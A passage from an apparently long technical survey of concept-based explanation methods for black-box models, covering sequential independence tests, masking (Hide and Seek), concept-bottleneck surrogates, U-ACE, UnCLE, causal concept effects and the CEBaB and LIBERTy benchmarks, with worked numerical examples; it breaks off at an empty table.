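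The local test did much better on 100 photographs of birds, with human labels for 14 concepts each. Its F1 score was 0.93 when S contained one or two concepts and 0.88 when it contained four. The task was relatively easy because seven of the concepts for each photograph were present in it and had been chosen because they were more common in that species than in other birds. A model that recognises the species will nearly always depend on such concepts, whatever features it uses.

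Agreement between models on ten easily separated classes of everyday photographs, without concept labels, was 0.51 for the global test, 0.54 for the conditional test and 0.45 for the linear model. It was 0.53 to 0.59 for the local test, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 on the birds. Teneggi and Sulam attribute the drop partly to the lack of human labels and partly to the difficulty of drawing suitable random inputs.

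### The need for a sampler

The conditional test's guarantee assumes that the auditor can draw a concept's value from its true distribution given the values of the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam estimated this distribution by picking a photograph at random, favouring those with similar values for the other concepts, and adding a little noise to its value for the concept being tested. Each estimate used the equivalent of 2,000 photographs. Using more makes the estimate steadier but includes photographs that match less well, and with enough of them the test no longer conditions on the other concepts.

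Small errors in the sampler can cause false alarms. Suppose it draws "cow" for 85% of the photographs with grass instead of 90%, and for 15% of those without grass instead of 10%. The real labels then match the predictions slightly better than the drawn ones do. With the same kernel and full stakes, a bettor would typically reach 20 in about 1,350 rounds and wrongly conclude that "cow" matters given "grass".

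In *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, He and Sutherland (2026) explain that sequential tests are especially vulnerable because the auditor can always collect more data, so any fixed error eventually becomes detectable. The assumption can't be dropped altogether, because no test can control false alarms for every continuous distribution and still detect dependence. Their own test estimates how much of the output and of the concept the other concepts explain, and bets on whether the remainders are related, rather than drawing replacement values. This greatly reduced false alarms in their experiments, though the exact guarantee still requires quantities that have to be estimated.

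Sampling also gets harder as the list of concepts grows. Teneggi and Sulam tested about 20 at a time, while a sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts a related method, model-X knockoffs, to such features in a language model. The method controls the false discovery rate. To make the calculation feasible, the paper's version first keeps only the most active features, so it can miss a rarely active feature that matters.

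### Near-duplicate concepts

Suppose the auditor's list contains both "stripes" and "black-and-white pattern", and the two always occur together. Given one, the sampler always draws the correct value for the other, so the payoff is 0 in every round. The conditional test therefore never rejects the null hypothesis for either concept, even if the model uses only stripes. Shapley values would at least divide the importance between the two concepts. The global test would find both important, but it would also find "cow" important in the farm example.

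If the concepts are only highly correlated, more data can help. A simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) used pairs of units that detected DNA patterns with a correlation of 0.9. With activations as input, tests of single units became reliable only at 2,000 samples. The paper's method groups similar units into a tree, tests the largest groups first, and moves to smaller ones only after a rejection. It found nearly every pair even with 200 samples, while keeping the probability of any false rejection near 5%. The method tests for information about the true outcome rather than the model's prediction, but an auditor could group concepts in the same way. They could then conclude that "stripes or black-and-white pattern" matters without claiming which one does.

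### Detection speed and the size of an effect

A rejection shows that the output depends on the concept, but not how strongly. In the farm example, a conditional test of "grass" given "cow" would typically take about 190 rounds with an exact sampler, the same kernel and full stakes. For the same model, it would take about 28 if cows were equally common with and without grass. The test is slower in the farm example because the presence or absence of a cow usually predicts whether there is grass, so the sampler's draws rarely differ from the real value.

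Noise also affects how quickly a test rejects. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that bet on how much a predictor's error grows when a random draw replaces an input's real value. If the average increase Δ is small and the error has a standard deviation of σ, the logarithm of wealth grows by at most about Δ²/(2σ²) per round. At that rate, with Δ = 0.1, wealth reaches 20 in about 150 rounds when σ is 0.5 and 600 when σ is 1. Ranking inputs by rejection time would put the less noisy input far ahead, although replacing either one increases the error by the same average amount.

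The betting strategy also affects a test's power. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) presents a strategy that made tests more powerful than earlier strategies did on a range of real and artificial problems. Rejection times are therefore comparable only between tests with the same kernel, sampler and betting strategy, and even then they reflect both how strong the dependence is and how easy it is to detect.

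## Explaining a black box by hiding concepts or fitting a simpler model

A betting test can show that a zebra classifier's output depends on stripes, but an auditor usually also wants to know how much the output changes when the stripes are removed. An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can estimate this in two ways. One is to hide the concept in a picture and query the model again. The other is to fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the model's outputs from concept labels, and use its weights as concept scores.

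### How Hide and Seek hides a concept

Tokas and colleagues call their masking method Hide and Seek. It starts from the concept's name, a collection of unlabelled images and SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. The method has six steps:

1. Turn a phrase such as "a photo of stripes" into a vector. Subtract the average vector of many unrelated words, because texts and images occupy different regions of SigLIP's vector space. Then adjust the vectors of all the concepts so that they are at right angles to each other.
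2. Retrieve the 50 images whose vectors are most similar to the concept vector.
3. Cut each image into square patches and compare each patch with the concept vector. Select the patches whose similarity exceeds μ + 1.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. About 7% of patches qualify.
4. Fill the selected patches in seven ways: with black, white, a neutral colour, noise, blurred noise, a blurred copy of the original, or the original in complementary colours. Keep the version that moves the image's SigLIP vector most directly away from the concept.
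5. Query the black box with the original x and the masked image x̃. The local score is f(x) − f(x̃).
6. Average the local scores, leaving out images with failed masks, and divide the average by the standard deviation of the scores.

The division in step 6 is meant to lower the scores of concepts that SigLIP represents badly, since their local scores tend to be erratic. It also lowers the scores of concepts whose effects really do vary. In the earlier example, hiding the stripes lowered the probability of "zebra" by 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10. The average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the final score is about 1.5. If hiding the mane lowered the probability by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, its score would be 0.02/0.01 = 2. The mane would outrank the stripes even though its average effect is one twentieth as large, so an auditor should look at the averages too.

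The global score also describes the 50 retrieved images, not the images the model usually receives. The most striped pictures in a collection may include shirts and deckchairs, for which the probability of "zebra" is already close to 0 and can hardly fall further.

### The comparison with TCAV and surrogates

Tokas and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. They fine-tuned three image classifiers on each dataset. CelebA provided 26 concepts and the classes "male" and "attractive", and COCO-Stuff provided 103 concepts and 20 classes. To get reference values, they blacked out each concept in 100 images that contained it and averaged the drop in the class's probability. People had outlined the regions to black out in CelebA, and a detection and segmentation program outlined them in COCO-Stuff.

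The table gives the rank correlation between these reference values and each method's global scores. PCBM stands for post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a surrogate described below. The name in brackets is the network that supplied the model's concept scores.

| Dataset and classifier | Hide and Seek | TCAV | PCBM (ResNet-18) | PCBM (SigLIP) | PCBM (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.208 | 0.149 |
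| CelebA, ViT | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.258 | 0.291 | 0.201 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.163 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, ViT | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 0.199 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.059 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek did best in every row, though only narrowly in the last. It kept its advantage on CelebA when it retrieved portraits from two other collections instead. The correlation for ResNet-18 fell from 0.615 to 0.571 with the first collection and 0.463 with the second, still well above TCAV's. Faces in the second collection are cropped so tightly that necklaces and bald heads are often outside the frame.

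The result depends more heavily on the vision-language model. Tokas and colleagues chose SigLIP and the number of images by checking which options agreed best with the same reference values. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP and changing nothing else gave a correlation of 0.237 for ResNet-18 on CelebA, below TCAV's. Dropping both vector adjustments raised it to 0.409. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no reference values to guide these choices.

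Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may favour methods that mask, because the reference values also came from masking. TCAV measures the effect of a small step inside the network, and it can do that correctly without predicting the effect of a black patch.

They replied with a separate experiment that gave the classifiers a shortcut. They pasted a coloured block, with one colour per class, into between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each rate. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less it should rely on real concepts, so the average size of the concept scores should fall. They correlated this average with the classifier's accuracy on images without blocks minus its accuracy on images with them. This difference becomes more negative as reliance on the block grows, so a good method should have a high positive correlation.

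| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |

This partly answers the objection, because the accuracy gap was measured without masking. But the test averages over all the concepts for each classifier, so it cannot show whether a method ranks them correctly. A method that hid random patches might also pass, since a classifier that relies only on the block should react little to changes elsewhere.

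### What else a mask hides or adds

A masked photograph differs from the model's training images, so the model may react to the mask itself. Suppose covering any 7% of a zebra photograph lowers the probability of "zebra" by 0.15. Every concept's local score then includes 0.15 caused by the mask rather than by the loss of the concept. A simple control would be to mask random patches of the same size and subtract the resulting drop from the score.

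Each filling has side effects. Black, white and neutral patches are unnaturally flat, and noise adds visible static. Blurring looks more natural but preserves the region's average colour, so a red beak stays reddish. Complementary colours leave every edge intact, including the edges of the stripes. Having seven fillings to choose from helps, but step 4 selects the one that best removes the concept for SigLIP, and that filling may affect the classifier quite differently.

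The mask size is also a compromise. A threshold that selects about 7% of patches suits a mouth or a hat, but it leaves most of the sky visible when the sky fills half the picture, and it hides part of the face along with a small earring.

Like saliency maps, masks also cannot separate concepts that occupy the same pixels. A mask over the mouth hides lipstick and a moustache as well as a smile. If a classifier uses lipstick to recognise women, masking smiles can change its output even though the classifier doesn't use smiling. Placing the concept vectors at right angles helps SigLIP distinguish "smile" from "lipstick", but it can't help if both are in the same patches.

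Tokas and colleagues say that the method cannot score concepts that have no location, such as lighting or happiness, because there is nothing to mask. They still use "blurry" as one of their examples, and the skateboard photographs with the highest scores for it did show motion blur. That suggests that the method can find blurry pictures, but it is unclear what hiding blurriness in a few patches would mean.

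The method's main advantage is that f can be any number computed from the output. For ten captioning models, including GPT-4o, Tokas and colleagues added up the probabilities of words such as "he" and "man" in each caption and subtracted those of words such as "she" and "woman". They then hid objects one at a time. In nine models, "tie" was among the 20 of 79 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards male words, and in seven, "cake" was among the 20 that pushed them most strongly towards female words. Results such as "carrot", which made a top-20 list in six models, are weaker evidence, because one or two of the 79 objects would reach six even if the models ranked them at random.

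Tokas and colleagues also explained PRUE, a model that finds crop fields in pairs of satellite images, one from planting season and one from harvest. Hiding complex cultivation patterns in either image barely changed the output, but hiding them in both changed it a lot. They conclude that PRUE has learned that these patterns look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image alone provides enough information. Similarly, if a classifier can recognise zebras by either their stripes or their mane, hiding only one at a time would give both concepts a score near zero.

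### Reading the weights of a surrogate

Fitting a surrogate does not require altering the images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) developed the version in the table above in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, although they wanted to replace a classifier rather than explain one. They take an image's embedding h from a frozen network. For each concept, they also take a vector vᵢ, which can be a CAV or the text embedding of the concept's name. The concept score is cᵢ(x) = h · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖². A sparse linear model then predicts the true class from these scores.

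Two changes turn this into an explanation of a black box. The linear model has to predict the black box's output f(x) instead of the true class, and the embedding has to come from another network, such as CLIP, because the black box's own is hidden. For a numerical output, the auditor then chooses the weights wᵢ and constant b that minimise

average of [f(x) − b − Σwᵢcᵢ(x)]² + λ[αΣ|wᵢ| + (1 − α)Σwᵢ²].

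The first term measures the fit. The second, called an elastic net penalty, keeps the weights small and sets many of them to zero. The weights that remain are the global concept scores.

The formula includes all the concepts at once, so its weights can separate influences that simple averages mix together. The earlier model predicts "farm" exactly when a photograph contains grass. With predictions and labels coded as +1 and −1, its prediction equals the grass label, so an unpenalised fit gives "grass" a weight of 1 and "cow" a weight of 0, whereas the symmetric measure gave "cow" 0.8.

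Like the conditional tests, this requires accurate labels. If a labeller gets a random 10% of the grass labels wrong, the best-fitting weights are 0.49 for "grass" and 0.49 for "cow".

A surrogate also has to fit the original model closely. In 2022 experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a replacement model with only eight concepts came close to the original on one set of skin lesions, where a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.963 to 0.947. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. Adding a second linear model that reads the embedding directly raised accuracy to 68.0%. This helps someone who needs an accurate classifier, but in an explanation it would improve the fit by adding a part that no concept describes.

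### A good fit with arbitrary weights

A close fit does not even show that the concept scores measure the named concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random vectors in place of the concept vectors can give competitive accuracy. Suppose the embedding has two units, z₁ and z₂, and the output is 3z₁ + z₂. An analyst picks two random directions, calls z₁ + z₂ "stripes" and z₁ − z₂ "mane", and finds that

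2 × stripes + 1 × mane = 3z₁ + z₂

for every picture. The fit is perfect and the names mean nothing. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case for embeddings that vary in only m independent directions. Any m random projections will almost always retain the whole embedding, so a suitable last step can recover the original prediction exactly. Since m may be far smaller than the number of units, a moderately long list of concepts can be enough.

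The second problem arises when concepts are correlated, even if their scores are accurate. Suppose "stripes" and "black-and-white pattern" have the same score s in every photograph, and the zebra logit is 4s. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4), (2, 2) and (104, −100) all reproduce the logit exactly. A penalty on squared weights selects (2, 2), while a penalty on absolute weights is equally small for any two nonnegative weights that sum to 4. Because all these weights fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the penalty or the software.

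Two almost irrelevant concepts can produce a worse result. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, consider an output that equals some property u and two concept scores that mostly measure an unrelated property v:

c₁ = 0.02u + 0.98v and c₂ = 0.01u + 0.99v.

Neither concept carries much information about u, but 99c₁ − 98c₂ equals u exactly because the contributions of v cancel. (The paper omits the minus sign.) A linear fit without a penalty therefore gives the concepts weights of 99 and −98. If slightly different example pictures swapped the coefficients 0.02 and 0.01, the weights would become −98 and 99. The fit would still be perfect, but both large weights would have changed sign. The same arithmetic gave joint scores of −9 and 10 for Concept Gradient.

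Long lists of concepts make an explanation more likely to rank an irrelevant concept above a relevant one. Piratla and colleagues show this for a simple linear model with one relevant concept and noisy concept vectors. The probability that an ordinary fit ranks the relevant concept first falls exponentially with the number of irrelevant concepts.

### Penalising uncertain concepts

Their remedy, U-ACE, gives each concept its own penalty. If εₖ is the average uncertainty in the scores for concept k and wₖ is the concept's weight, the penalty is proportional to εₖ²wₖ². A concept with uncertain scores therefore gets a large weight only if the evidence for it is much stronger. In the example with u and v, the weights would be at most about 0.01 and 0.005. Because U-ACE is a Bayesian method, it also gives the uncertainty of each weight.

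U-ACE estimates εₖ from how well the explained model's last hidden layer can reproduce CLIP's scores for the concept. If the layer reproduces them poorly, the model probably does not encode the concept, and the penalty is high. This estimate requires the model's activations, so U-ACE is not a black-box method. An auditor without access to them might use the disagreement between several labelling models instead, but Piratla and colleagues did not test this.

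A 2023 study explained a scene classifier using 730 concepts. For reference, it fitted a surrogate to human concept labels, ranked the concepts by weight and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1. For the top 20 concepts in this reference ranking, U-ACE's ranks differed by 0.09 on one dataset and 0.11 on another. The ranks from an ordinary surrogate fitted to CLIP's scores differed by 0.16 and 0.18, and TCAV's by 0.13 and 0.41. The ordinary surrogate's ten most important concepts included "towel rack" for "coast" and "candlestick" for "runway".

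However, the reference is a questionable standard. Its ranks changed by 0.41 on average between the two datasets, more than those of the ordinary surrogate (0.33) or U-ACE (0.19).

Testing on classifiers whose flaws are already known is more informative. For 40 ImageNet classes, annotators had identified an incidental feature that classifiers tend to use, such as the door behind a doormat. Piratla and colleagues searched for these features among 2,020 words. U-ACE listed the right one among its top ten concepts for 25 classes and among its top 50 for 36. The ordinary surrogate did so for 22 and 29 classes. Piratla and colleagues measured only how many known features each method found, and they give just a few examples of how many wrong ones were listed as well.

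### Switching concepts on and off at random

Correlated concepts are a problem for surrogates because ordinary photographs rarely show one without the other. Editing the photographs can break the correlation. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) does this with a framework called UnCLE (originally ConLUX), which adapts four established black-box methods to use concepts instead of features.

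LIME and Kernel SHAP switch off random subsets of features in a single input, query the model on the results, and fit a linear formula to its outputs. Kernel SHAP weights the samples so that the formula's coefficients estimate Shapley values. Anchors looks for a short rule that is sufficient for the prediction, and LORE fits a decision tree that also shows what would change the prediction. UnCLE keeps these algorithms but switches off concepts instead of features. For photographs, a segmentation model finds the objects and an image generator paints over the ones to be removed so that they blend into the background. For texts, a language model writes sentences that have some of the listed concepts and lack others.

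If UnCLE removes the cow from half of the edited farm pictures and independently removes the grass from half, cow and grass are uncorrelated in the sample. A surrogate of the grass-only model would then give "cow" no weight, provided the edits are clean. The edited pictures also look more natural than masked ones. But no editor can remove a zebra's stripes and keep its black-and-white pattern, so UnCLE still can't separate concepts that are exact duplicates.

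Liu and colleagues checked the edits with a second model. An object detector confirmed that 98.1% of the edited photographs met the request, and the figures for texts were 94.7% to 98.1%. These checks cover only the requested concepts. If the generator tends to replace a cow with bare soil, it also removes grass, and the combined effect is attributed to "cow".

When Anchors used concepts instead of image regions or words, its rules applied to 11.2 percentage points more of the test inputs on average, and their predictions were correct 13.0 points more often. Liu and colleagues also used the explanations to predict whether edits would change the model's answer. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, predictions from UnCLE's combined explanations were right 91.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for EAC, an earlier concept method. The test images came from concept-level edits like UnCLE's own,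 which gave it an advantage similar to Hide and Seek's.

They also added a correlated concept to the list for a film-review classifier, and accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.9%. They take this as evidence that UnCLE is robust to correlation. The result shows that the fit remains good, as we would expect from the stripes example, but an auditor needs to know whether the weights remain reliable.

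Rules avoid weights but can hide errors in another way. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, treat a rule as a surrogate that predicts one class when its conditions hold and the other class when they don't. They argue that the rule's overall error limits the average error of the explanations. But explanations can have a low average error and still often be wrong in rare cases. Suppose 1% of photographs show stripes, and the model predicts "zebra" for half of these and for nothing else. The surrogate "zebra if striped" is wrong on only 0.5% of all photographs, but on half of the striped ones. Even the limit on the average can fail if each input gets its own rule, because the proof assumes that a single rule serves every input. If the photographs classified as "not zebra" get a rule with no conditions, the average error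 of the explanations is about 0.75%, although each rule's overall error is only 0.5%.

### Queries, labels and auxiliary models

The methods divide the work differently between the black box and other models:

| | Hide and Seek | Surrogate on photographs | UnCLE with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 per concept | 1 per photograph, shared by all concepts | 1,000 per explained input |
| Output required | A graded number | A number or a label | A graded number |
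| Concept labels | None | Human labels, or scores from another model | None |
| Auxiliary models | Vision-language model | None with human labels, otherwise a vision-language model | Segmentation model and generator |

For 26 concepts, Hide and Seek needs at most 2,600 queries. In Tokas and colleagues' comparison, the surrogates used all 162,770 training portraits, and the steps involving the black box took 430 to 482 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Hide and Seek on the same hardware. Estimating 26 weights doesn't require that many photographs, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. With 5,000 photographs, a surrogate would use more queries than Hide and Seek for 26 concepts but far fewer for 260, although its weights would be less stable with the longer list.

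All three can work without human concept labels, but errors by the auxiliary models then cause errors in the scores. In Hide and Seek, these errors mostly make a concept look less important. If SigLIP selects irrelevant patches in 30% of the pictures, an average drop of 0.40 becomes 0.28, and the greater spread of the drops lowers the normalised score further. In a surrogate, errors in one concept's labels can shift weight from that concept to another, as they did from "grass" to "cow".

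Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that random labelling mistakes can largely cancel out when a network first learns to recognise a concept from many labels. The farm example had no such step, and the noisy labels went directly into the surrogate. Learning a concept vector first can therefore help, but not if the mistakes are systematic. If a vision-language model always applies "sky" and "clouds" together, the learned scores will not distinguish the two, however many pictures it labels.

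Human labels from another dataset carry a different risk, because a concept such as stripes may look different there. Tokas and colleagues also found that 27 of the 170 concepts in a widely used set of images cropped from Broden had unreliable labels, among them "clock" and "mouth", and excluded them. To detect differences between datasets, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the labelled pictures from the ones under audit. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the error in the concept scores may be. Their bound on this error adds half of a measure of separability to the error on the labelled pictures, so it guarantees nothing if the classifier separates the two sets perfectly. An auditor can run this test before labelling concepts in the pictures under audit or querying the black box.

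## Causal effects of concepts and tests against them

Tokas and colleagues evaluated Hide and Seek with masks much like its own, and Liu and colleagues evaluated UnCLE with similar edits. Testing more independently requires a definition of a concept's effect that does not come from any one method. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined the effect as the model's average output with the concept added to every input, minus its average output with the concept removed from every input.

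### The effect of an intervention

As a formula, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The notation do(c = 1) means that someone sets the concept to 1 in every input, regardless of what would normally have determined it. The ordinary average E[f(x) | c = 1] covers only the inputs in which the concept happened to occur.

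For the model that depends only on grass, let f(x) be 1 for "farm" and 0 otherwise. The ordinary averages of f(x) with and without cows are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. But adding or removing cows without changing the grass leaves every prediction the same, so the causal concept effect of "cow" is 0. The effect of "grass" is 1.

The individual causal concept effect is the same comparison for one input:

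ICaCE(x) = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x′ is the counterfactual version of x, the input as it would have been with a different value of the concept. If the model outputs probabilities for several classes, the individual effect is a vector with one entry per class.

Individual effects can show an influence that the average does not. In the earlier model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, adding a concept raises the output by 1 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 for the other half, so the average effect is 0 even though the output always changes.

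Goyal and colleagues illustrated the definition with artificial pictures of a single bar, red or green and horizontal or vertical. They trained a network to recognise the bar's orientation, and because they could repaint any bar, they could compute the effect of colour exactly. The effect was zero when colour and orientation were unrelated. It was also zero when 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green, because the network had enough training data to learn to ignore colour. However, colour had a TCAV score of 1.0 in this biased dataset.

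They suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused the error. This is plausible, since a CAV for "green" would then point partly towards "vertical". But TCAV also ignores the size of the sensitivities, so a tiny, consistent response to colour would have been enough to produce a score of 1.0.

### When cows change the grass

The effect of 0 for cows assumes that adding a cow does not affect whether there is grass. Suppose instead that farmers sow grass wherever they keep cows, and that nothing else connects the two. Grass would appear in 90% of the photographs if every place had cows, and in 10% if none did. An intervention on cows would then change the share of "farm" predictions by 0.8.

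This is the total effect, which includes the changes that a concept causes in other concepts. The direct effect, with the grass held fixed, is still 0. Grass is a mediator because the effect of cows passes through it. If rural locations tended to have both cows and grass, but cows and grass didn't influence each other, location would be a confounder and the total effect of cows would be 0 again.

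The photographs, labels and predictions are identical in all these cases, so the analyst cannot tell from them which total effect is correct. The analyst has to assume a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to every concept it influences.

The total effect can even have the opposite sign from the association. Suppose that 540 of the 1,000 photographs come from pastures, including all 500 with cows, and that the cows have eaten 50 pastures bare. Then 90% of the pastures with cows have grass, as do all 40 without cows. If the two groups are otherwise alike, cows lower the share of "farm" predictions in pastures by 0.1. Across all 1,000 photographs, cows and "farm" predictions can still be as strongly associated as before.

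Goyal and colleagues define CaCE by changing one concept while holding the others fixed, so it measures a direct effect. They note that this may be impossible when concepts are mutually exclusive. Later work also uses the name CaCE for the total effect, which can cause confusion. An auditor checking whether a hiring model treats a woman differently from an equally qualified man needs the direct effect of gender, but needs the total effect to also count the consequences of unequal access to education.

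### Estimating effects with only inputs and outputs

Measuring an individual effect takes two queries to the model, one for x and one for x′, so black-box access is enough. Producing x′ is the difficult part. For example, to measure how "male" affects a classifier that recognises doctors, an analyst would ideally replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximated such pairs with a variational autoencoder, a generative model that can produce two pictures from the same random input but with different values of the concept. They warn that the generator can learn the correlations in its training data, and so add cars when someone asks for bicycles.

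For texts, there are three common ways to find x′:

- People rewrite the text to change one concept and keep everything else.
- A language model does the rewriting, following instructions about which concepts to change and which to keep.
- The analyst looks for an existing text that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. This is called matching.

Matching produces no unnatural text, but it needs a pool of texts with concept labels. The concepts matched on determine which effect it estimates. If two matched texts agree on every other concept, the mediators stay the same and the difference in output estimates the direct effect. To estimate the total effect, they should agree on the confounders but be free to differ in the mediators.

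Gat, Calderon and colleagues compared language-model edits with matching in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023). According to *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), Gat and colleagues found that the edits gave the most accurate explanations of models that rate restaurant reviews. They also found that averaging over several matches works better than using only the closest one.

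### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Once the individual effects are known, an analyst can check how well an explanation method predicts them. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) measured the error in three ways. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the true and predicted effect vectors, the norm difference only their lengths, and the Euclidean distance reflects both. Toker and colleagues average the three and call the result the error distance.

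Suppose an edit to a review changes the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by (−0.6, 0.2, 0.4), and a method predicts (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The direction is right, so the cosine distance is 0. The predicted vector is half as long as the true one, so the other two distances are both 0.37 and the error distance is 0.25. If the method predicted (0.6, −0.2, −0.4), the length would be right but the direction reversed, so the cosine distance would be 2, its maximum, and the error distance would be 1.17.

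Many concept scores are not on the scale of the model's output, so a large error distance may only mean that the units differ. Order-faithfulness avoids this problem by building on Gat and colleagues' condition that a faithful explanation ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. If better food raises the probability of "positive" by 0.4 and better service raises it by 0.1, scores of 8 for food and 5 for service put the two concepts in the right order.

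For individual inputs, Toker and colleagues compare two changes at a time and calculate the share of classes for which the explanation orders them correctly. The comparison is signed, so a change that lowers a probability by 0.6 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. For global explanations, they rank concepts by the size of their average effects and calculate the share of concept pairs in the right order. A random ranking orders half of the pairs correctly on average.

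### CEBaB: restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, uses models that are now old. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to edit them so that they described the food, service, ambience or noise as good or bad, or didn't mention it. This gave 15,089 texts, including the originals. For 99% of the edits, most of the five people who checked the text agreed that it made the intended change.

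They then fine-tuned four language models to predict the overall rating and compared several explanation methods. The table gives the errors for BERT, one of the four, when it predicted ratings of one to five stars. Lower values are better.

| Method | Access to the model | Cosine | Norm difference | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on concept labels | Outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Difference in average outputs | Outputs | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
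| Surrogate (S-Learner) | Outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | Internal | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Internal | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| INLP | Internal | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | Retraining | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Random predictions | None | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The surrogate is a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concept labels. INLP repeatedly removes the directions from which a linear classifier can detect the concept, and CausaLM trains a second model whose internal representation lacks the concept.

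Abraham and colleagues intended matching as a simple baseline, but it had the smallest norm difference and was close to the best on direction. TCAV and ConceptSHAP predicted direction little better than random predictions, if at all, for all four models.

The cosine distance of 1.00 for the adapted version of TCAV is unsurprising and does not show that gradients are uninformative, because TCAV had less information than matching and the surrogate. It received no information about which change the editor had made, so it gave a review the same score whether the editor had removed a comment about the food or reversed it. Matching and the surrogate received the change and also labels for the other concepts, which classifiers predicted from the text. Abraham and colleagues note this difference.

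TCAV seemed to do better when BERT predicted only whether a review was positive or negative. Its Euclidean error matched the surrogate's at 0.31, but its cosine distance was still 1.00. Most edits probably changed the prediction very little, so a method that always predicted almost no effect would also have had a low Euclidean error.

The reference values are also noisy. For 176 combinations of review and goal, two edits were available, and most of these pairs differed by no more than one star in their overall rating. But one star is more than the average effect of changing the noise concept from bad to good, 0.72 stars.

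The benchmark shows why the true effect has to be measured on the model's predictions rather than on people's ratings. Changing service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average but raised BERT's predictions by 1.42 stars. An explanation that matched the human ratings would have understated the effect of service on BERT's predictions.

### LIBERTy: texts from an explicit causal model

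Toker and colleagues argue that human edits favour language-model edits, because both people and language models make small changes to the original text. Their own benchmark, LIBERTy, appeared in January 2026 and generates its texts from causal models that specify how each concept depends on the others. It has three datasets:

- Interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether they experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work.
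- Online posts about symptoms, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
- Job applicants' personal statements, from which it predicts one of three levels of quality.

An applicant's education level in the last dataset is 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) plus random noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). For example, a Hispanic woman aged 33–44 is coded 1 for race, 1 for age group and 0 for gender. If the noise is 0.5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her experience is 0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education plus noise. With no noise, this is 0.8, which rounds to 1, or 6 to 10 years.

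To find the effect of age, the procedure changes the age code to 2 (45–55), keeps the noise the same and recalculates everything that depends on age. Education becomes 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Experience becomes 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, which also rounds to 2, meaning 11 to 25 years. The language model GPT-4o then writes a statement for each version of the applicant. Both prompts use the same narrative template and invented background, and GPT-4o always chooses the most likely next word, so generating the statements adds no randomness. The difference between the explained model's outputs for the two statements is the total effect of age, including its effects through education and experience.

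Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The tests used between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts per dataset.

### Which methods predicted the effects

The table shows how well the methods explained individual predictions. Lower error distance and higher order-faithfulness are better. "All models" is the average over the five models and three datasets.

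| Method | Error distance, all models | Order-faithfulness, all models | Order-faithfulness, DeBERTa | Order-faithfulness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
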